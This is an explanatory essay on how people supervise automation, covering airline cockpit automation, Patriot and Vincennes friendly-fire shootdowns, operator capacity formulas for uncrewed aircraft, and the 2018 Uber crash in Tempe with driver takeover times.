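The FAA had known for years that crews could struggle with several alarms at once. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after a pilot accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing and the crew fought the autopilot. After the crash, the FAA formed a team that included European regulators and outside researchers. The team reviewed accidents and incident reports, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots.

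The FAA's 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and in their awareness of its modes and the aircraft's path. It made 51 recommendations covering design, training and regulation. In a passage the NTSB quotes, it also warned 22 years before the Lion Air crash that secondary alerts could make it difficult for a crew to "discern the primary failure".

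For *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of regulators and industry specialists studied 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and others, and observers' records of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. The group found that pilots still confused modes and made errors in programming the flight computers, and that some relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. The Associated Press, which saw a draft in 2011, reported that in more than 60 per cent of the accidents pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls.

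That percentage describes accidents and is little help in estimating how often automation causes trouble on a normal flight. The group concluded from the observers' records that pilots regularly prevent harm by coping with equipment faults, changed clearances and other surprises. These successes rarely appear in accident statistics.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge had expected unused manual skills to deteriorate. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about.

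The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight: working out where they were without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

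The results partly contradict Bainbridge, since the hand movements lasted better than she had feared, but they support her warning about knowledge. They suggest that an airline can't solve the problem just by having its pilots hand-fly more approaches in good weather with the map switched on. The study had only 16 pilots and no measurements from before they began using automation, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. It also does not show that mind-wandering caused the errors, because pilots who find navigation difficult may also be the ones who stop following it.

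### Changes in certification and training

In a 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that a fault could set off, and the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also called for displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. Such displays could have helped all three accident crews that struggled with alarms, though they would depend on sensors that might be wrong.

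The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and normally acts only once per event, and pilots must train for the fault in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification, including how manufacturers account for pilots' responses. The FAA finished revising its general rule on system safety in August 2024. The changes deal mainly with hidden failures that become dangerous when a second fault occurs, so they cover only part of what the NTSB had asked for.

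Since March 2019, US airline pilots have had to use simulators to practise full stalls, unusual attitudes and manual flight without reliable airspeed. In 2022, the FAA advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand and to treat monitoring as a skill that needs training. These measures quite directly address what went wrong on Air France 447. But crews usually know that a simulator session will include a failure, so they get less practice at responding to surprises.

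### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Through it, pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA has no power to punish people who report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

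All three later disasters also had forerunners. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). Japan published its findings on the near-collision 11 days after the Überlingen collision. Before Air France 447 crashed, European regulators had analysed earlier cases of iced pitot probes and decided not to require replacements. Modifications to the aircraft began two days before the crash, according to AVweb. The Lion Air captain who survived the MCAS fault told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments, but the NTSB's account of his report does not mention the stabiliser.

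Collecting reports does not prevent collisions unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. TCAS issued no resolution advisories because it does not give them at such low altitudes. The NTSB found 85 earlier cases, between October 2021 and December 2024, in which an airliner and a helicopter there had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. Nobody had used these records to separate the airliner and helicopter routes.

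### What automation can take credit for

Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades when pilots became supervisors. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack fell by a factor of about 39, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes.

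Some of this improvement clearly comes from automatic systems. TCAS and ground-proximity warnings are designed to prevent specific kinds of accident, and autopilots hold a course more precisely than a tired person can. But engines, weather forecasts, radar, maintenance, training and incident reporting improved in the same decades. Manufacturers' figures show fewer fatal accidents per flight in newer, more automated airliners, but the airlines that can afford them often have better airports and stronger regulators too. No airline has flown modern aircraft without automation, so nobody can say how much of the reduction automation caused.

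Airlines also achieved this record with two trained pilots, controllers, maintenance crews and a regulator. Manufacturers have proposed having one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this to be as safe as flying with two, and in 2026 airliners still fly with two pilots on duty. On Air France 447, two pilots were at the controls while the third rested nearby. He returned to the cockpit 52 seconds after his colleague first called him, and by then the aircraft was in a deep stall.

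## Air defence and uncrewed aircraft, from 1988: little time and many machines

Airline pilots supervise one aircraft, and nearly all the information on their instruments is about it. An air-defence crew judges other people's aircraft from symbols on a screen, which a computer has often already labelled. The crew may kill people on its own side if it believes a wrong label, or be killed by an incoming missile if it doubts a correct one for too long.

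Armed forces also want one person to supervise several uncrewed aircraft. That person may have plenty of time to supervise any one of them, but not all of them at once.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

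The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. Navy investigators found that its recordings showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members were reporting that it was descending. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Ding (2024) argues that the choices officials and contractors made in developing the software were central to its part in the accident, though he does not deny that people also made mistakes.

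The accident was well known among specialists in human factors, but it apparently had little influence on the Army's own air-defence system, the Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, went through two decades of the Army's assessments of how well the Patriot suited its operators. None of them mentioned the Vincennes. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

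### How the Patriot shares the work

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. A small crew supervises from a van. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale.

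According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), one of the contractor's engineers said the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many other objects in the sky and mistakes are more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

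The Army changed its mind because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They hit no friendly aircraft, although Hawley heard of several close calls, and the Army trusted the system much more after the war.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves.

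The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. Several concern IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a radio signal challenges an aircraft and its equipment replies with a code. Almost every protection against such a mistake had failed:

| Protection | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. |
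| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes. |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. |
| Safe routes | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' arcs of fire when they wrote the procedures for returning aircraft. |
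| The crew's judgement | The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. |

The missing communications equipment was probably a common cause of two of these failures. Without it, the crew lacked the wider picture, and the British investigators thought its absence might also explain why the battery had trouble getting the codes. They call the battery "autonomous", meaning that it worked without direct links to headquarters, not that it fired without a human decision.

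US Central Command's investigators gave more weight to the aircraft's equipment, blaming the IFF failure for the misidentification and finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both accounts can be true, because a working IFF reply would have prevented the launch, but so many aircraft were flying that some were bound to have faulty equipment, and the crew had no other reliable way of recognising those aircraft.

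McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied Leveson's method to the accident and compared the two crews' actions. On the way back, the Tornado's crew noted that the IFF switches were in the right position and reasonably, but wrongly, concluded that the system was working. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew would have had to know that theirs was not working. The Patriot crew received no IFF reply and took this as further evidence of a missile, which was also a reasonable but wrong conclusion.

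The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, but Hawley says less than 10 seconds. They may have measured from different points, such as when the track appeared and when the computer labelled it. The crew might have had time to radio the next battery in a minute, but not in 10 seconds. The British investigators thought that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting could have been fatal, however, if the target had been a real missile.

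### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports, from Central Command's summary, that one Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected a missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the missile's target. The three groups of operators grew more confident because they agreed with each other. The Patriots destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant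 Nathan White.

Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The three groups used the same kind of equipment and had heard each other's reports, so a common cause could mislead them all. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

The accounts also differ on the order to fire. In the Washington Post's version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's, the tactical director there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. If Hawley is right, this was a mode error like those of airline pilots, because the order would have been harmless in the other mode. Commanders had introduced the standby rule to give people a second look, but it meant that readying a launcher in automatic mode was enough to fire it.

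### Why trusting the computer seemed reasonable

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, hitting eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days.

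American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in all, according to Hawley, and two were friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 friendly flights, which sounds like an excellent record. An operator with a missile symbol on the screen needs a different figure, the chance that this particular symbol is wrong:

$$P(\text{friendly} \mid \text{engaged}) = \frac{Fe}{Fe + Md}$$

Here $F$ is the number of friendly flights, $e$ the share of them that crews engage by mistake, $M$ the number of enemy missiles and $d$ the share of them that crews engage. With 41,000 flights, two mistakes and nine missiles, all engaged, the result is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the result would have been 0.2 per cent.

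The calculation is rough, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot, but it supports the board's main criticism. The system worked largely automatically, and operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, in which nearly every alarm is real, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The record was even worse for anti-radiation missiles, since Hawley's count implies that the Tornado was the only target American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

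The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and the board thought people wrongly assumed that radars and command posts routinely shared data. In a third incident, which fits this finding, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

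### What the crews had practised

Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully correct this, and that the crews' training never covered the problem. Testers had assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody had checked whether they could. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

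In their 2005 report for the Army, written after the shootdowns, Hawley and colleagues use a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to explain the problem. Rasmussen distinguished skilled movements that need little thought, actions that follow a known rule, and reasoning about situations that no rule covers. Automation usually takes over much of the first two kinds of work and leaves the third to people. But Patriot crews trained mainly on drills of the form "if you see X, do Y". They were practising the kind of task that the computer could already do, and had little practice in deciding when it was wrong.

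They thought training should cover the facts about the system, how to judge what to do, and the buttons that carry out the decision. They saw crews learn the facts in the classroom and the buttons in a simulator, but get little training in judgement. They recommended realistic exercises followed by detailed feedback, over enough time to develop expertise. They also cited research suggesting that experts can keep track of a situation with less effort and recover faster after an interruption, which would help a supervisor who has to take over suddenly.

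### More control for operators

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. These corridors are a form of decoupling, and they help even if a crew has only seconds to decide.

Giving people more control takes time they may not have. The Army tried adding a better-informed command post that would decide whether to fire, instead of the small crews in the vans. Hawley welcomed the idea but wanted evidence that it could work fast enough. In a 2006 test of this arrangement and of new software, he still saw mistaken engagements like those of 2003, and the soldiers' training was again inadequate.

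Such mistakes have continued. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had 10 seconds to decide. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on the role of operators in air defence, examines this case alongside Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to a Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also nearly hit another F/A-18, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both events to many problems, some of them systemic.

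### What US policy asks of human judgement

The Department of Defense's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the revised text, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

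The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected. By these definitions, the Patriot seems to be semi-autonomous in one mode and autonomous in the other. Senior officials generally must approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

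Whether or not a weapon needs that approval, the Department must test it under realistic conditions and train the people who use it. Operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. These rules address much of what went wrong in 2003, including the confusion over "ready". They do not specify how many seconds an operator needs to make a meaningful judgement, so she could have a veto but too little time to use it well.

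### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Crews in Iraq had too little time for a single decision. Someone supervising several uncrewed aircraft can also run short of time, because she must divide her attention among them. Fan-out is researchers' term for the number of aircraft one person can supervise effectively.

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a way to estimate it in 2003, for robots in general. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to bring it back up. One machine therefore takes up a fraction $IT/(NT+IT)$ of her time. She is fully occupied when the number of machines multiplied by this fraction equals one, which gives

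$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

In other words, while one machine works unattended, she can deal with $NT/IT$ others.

Suppose a surveillance aircraft can fly for 10 minutes before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 2 minutes to give one. The estimated number of aircraft she can handle is $10/2 + 1$, or six. This estimate assumes that each aircraft needs an instruction exactly when she finishes with another, and that she always notices and understands the request at once.

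Missy Cummings, who had used the phrase "on the loop" for supervisors, and Paul Mitchell corrected the estimate for waiting in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). (UAVs are uncrewed aerial vehicles.) Their formula is

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + \sum WTI + \sum WTQ + \sum WTSA} + 1$$

$WTI$ is the time an aircraft waits while the operator reorients herself and works out what it needs. $WTQ$ is the time it waits in a queue while she deals with other aircraft. $WTSA$ is the time it waits because her situation awareness has lapsed and she has not noticed that it needs her. Each sum is the total of all waits of one kind.

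In the example, suppose an aircraft typically waits 0.5 minutes while the operator reorients herself, 1 minute in the queue and 1.5 minutes because she hasn't noticed it. These waits raise the denominator from 2 minutes to 5, and the estimate falls from six aircraft to $10/5 + 1$, or three.

The correction is fairly crude. While an aircraft is queuing, the operator is busy with another one, so the formula does not describe how she spends her time. The waits also depend on how many aircraft she has, so a designer cannot assume that waits measured with four aircraft will be the same with eight. Still, the simple estimate leaves out a lot. In a simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, adding the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and lapses in situation awareness were the largest cause. Even with highly automated aircraft that acted unless the operator objected, the reduction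 was 36 per cent.

### An experiment with 8, 12 and 16 missiles

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain directly tested how many vehicles one person can supervise in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise simulated missiles that flew themselves but could change targets in flight. When an urgent new target appeared, the participant had to decide which missile to send there while handling other tasks. Each participant supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles.

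Performance dropped clearly at 16, where participants did significantly worse on three measures and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain pointed to similar results for air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also found that performance fell once people were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time, and suggested using this threshold to plan staffing.

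The 70 per cent threshold is probably more useful to other industries than the number of missiles. A person who can manage 12 missiles that fly themselves and need only an occasional change of target may not be able to manage 12 aircraft that are searching for something. In the surveillance example, each aircraft takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so the threshold would allow four.

### When everyone needs help at once

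A simple result from the mathematics of queues helps explain why performance might suffer well before an operator is fully occupied. Suppose a large number of aircraft ask for help at random moments, independently of each other, and each request takes 2 minutes. If the operator is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of her time, the average wait before she starts on a request is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho \times IT}{2(1-\rho)}$$

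| Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 minute |
| 70 per cent | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 90 per cent | 9 minutes |
| 95 per cent | 19 minutes |

Going from 50 to 70 per cent adds little more than a minute, but going from 90 to 95 adds ten minutes, because she has almost no spare time to work off a queue.

Even this is optimistic, because requests are often not independent. Suppose an enemy jams the satellite navigation of six aircraft at once. Each still needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention and will leave its safe area within 5 minutes. She rescues one after 2 minutes and another after 4, but is too late for the other four. She may be able to handle six aircraft when their requests are spread out, but not when they all come in the same minute. A fleet of driverless taxis has the same problem if a single event stops many of them.

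Better automation can conceal this problem. If each aircraft can fly for 58 minutes between requests that take 2 minutes to handle, the simple formula allows 30 aircraft per operator. But an event that affects all 30 at once leaves the last one waiting 58 minutes. Designers can give the operator more time, for example by having aircraft circle somewhere safe until they get help. Fifteen minutes of safe circling would be long enough for the operator to rescue all six jammed aircraft. Without that extra time, there must be enough operators on duty to handle an event that affects every aircraft.

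### Too little to do

Those extra staff have little to do on other days. Rescuing all six aircraft of the more independent type within 5 minutes would take three operators. In normal conditions, each operator would have 4 minutes of work an hour.

Hawley and colleagues warned that too little work can be more troublesome than too much, and that designers usually look only for overload. A general investigating the Patriot shootdowns had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

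In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and three colleagues had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they spent almost half the time distracted. The effect on performance varied a good deal, however. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent below the best, because he returned his attention to the vehicles often enough to notice when they needed input.

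This suggests that a supervisor does not have to watch the screen constantly, and that employers could give her other work to keep her alert, though this probably depends on how she learns that something is wrong. She can put the other work aside if the vehicle detects a problem and sounds an alarm, but if she has to spot the fault herself, the other work competes with her monitoring. In the experiments by Parasuraman's group, people with competing work missed the failures of a computer they had come to trust. The Patriot crews had a harder task, because their computer did raise an alarm and they had to notice that it was false.

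## Drivers as supervisors of automated cars, from 2014

Most people who supervise a partly automated car have no training for it, unlike pilots and air-defence crews, who train to supervise automation even if their training has gaps. These drivers learn what the car can and cannot do by driving it, and they often have only a second or two to correct a mistake.

In January 2014, SAE International, an engineering association, published a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Three of its levels show how the duties of the person in the driver's seat change:

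| Level | Who watches the road | What happens when the automation reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver takes over at once, perhaps without a warning. |
| 3 | The automation | The automation asks the driver to take over, and she must respond in time. |
| 4 | The automation | The automation brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. |

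A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but its sensors may miss a stopped lorry, and then it cannot warn the driver. She has to spot the hazard herself, and because she cannot know when one will appear, she has to watch constantly. People did this badly in Mackworth's and Parasuraman's experiments.

Cars at Level 3 and above have an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. At Level 3, the ADS must recognise when it is about to leave those conditions and request a takeover, in which a person takes control. Until then, the driver may watch a film but not sleep, because the car still depends on her response.

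The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it works. Engineers may design a test car for Level 4, but until they trust it, the person in the driver's seat has the duties of a Level 2 driver.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental ADS killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The ride-hailing company Uber had built the ADS. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, with the job of monitoring it and taking over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

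| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, about 107 metres ahead. The ADS classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The ADS treats it as stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object. The predicted path switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane. |
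| 2.6 | The ADS classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the ADS suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The ADS sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown. |
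| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the ADS changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which together showed her moving steadily across the road, and began tracking her as a new object. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it either treated her as stationary or predicted her path from how such objects usually move, which for vehicles and bicycles is along their lane.

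The ADS also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and operators said they routinely encountered people doing this.

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. The delay gave the ADS time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the ADS would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to react.

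Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. When the delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit, braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These rough estimates suggest that the delay mattered less than the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the ADS was tracking her but predicting the wrong path.

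An attentive driver would probably have done better. The NTSB thought that such a driver, coming out of the bend before the crash site, might not have noticed Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact, but would still have had two to four seconds to start responding. Vasquez had only about one second because she had been looking down. Her hands moved within about a second of her looking up, which is not a slow reaction. She spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads that evening looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

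### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have performed worse on the road.

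Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

If a second person had also looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently of Vasquez, nobody would have been watching the road for about 12 per cent of the trip. Two people can become complacent together or distract each other, so the benefit would probably have been smaller. But the NTSB also thought a colleague would have reminded the driver of her duties, and most people would find it harder to watch a video with a colleague beside them.

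Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using a phone. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore had evidence that the problem went beyond one careless employee, and the real number was probably higher because checks were so infrequent. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

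Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the automated driving system in control, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. Uber had no separate safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes.

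### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of an automated system can come to serve a similar purpose without anybody planning it. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had limited control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

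One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island. In a headline less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at length but wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish thinks such accounts gave too little weight to the instruments and the managers. Her other main example is the crew of Air France 447.

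Elish opens her article with Tempe, and parts of the case fit the idea well. Uber's engineers chose to discard tracking history and suppress braking, and its managers removed the second employee. None of them was in the car, and prosecutors declined to charge the company.

But there is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. The crews at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 were trying to solve a problem with confusing information. She had a clear view of the road and could have taken control of the car at any moment. Uber had trained her to expect pedestrians in the road and had told her not to use a phone. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch video. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Vigilance normally fades more gradually than that, and if operators could do this without consequences, some would take the job less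 seriously.

Her lawyers disputed part of this account. According to Newsday (2023), they said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's software was part of the distraction. She had instead told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Streaming records confirm that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it.

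No jury decided between these accounts, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Prosecutors had charged her in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carried at least one year in prison, according to the Arizona television station ABC15. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

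Both arguments can be right, because blaming one person does not excuse others. Vasquez neglected a duty she was able to perform, and Uber relied on every operator to perform that duty on every trip, after catching 18 who had not. The outcome still resembles a moral crumple zone in one respect, since the only person criminally charged had the least power over how the system worked.

### How long a takeover takes

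Designers of Level 3 systems need to know how much notice a driver needs to take over. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request or the appearance of the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers apparently took their time because the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

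The standard deviation describes how much the averages differ between experimental conditions, so a designer cannot use it to work out what share of individual drivers would be too slow.

Some studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | 1.35 seconds longer |
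| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results on closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious and take over before they have to.

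Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the effects multiply. For an urgent takeover at Level 3, with an audible request and a driver who is looking at something other than the road, the predicted average is

$$T = 2.15 \times e^{0.231H + 0.182R}$$

where $H$ is 1 if the driver is holding a device and $R$ is 1 if she has to allow for other road users. Otherwise they are 0. With neither, the average is 2.15 seconds, and with both it is about 3.25. At 100 km/h, the extra 1.1 seconds corresponds to about 30 metres of road.

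An average is also a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash, because studies leave out people who never respond and so have no takeover time to measure. If 99 drivers take over in 2.7 seconds and the hundredth never responds, the reported average can still be 2.7 seconds. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and many take over several times in one session. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore warned against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe amount of notice.

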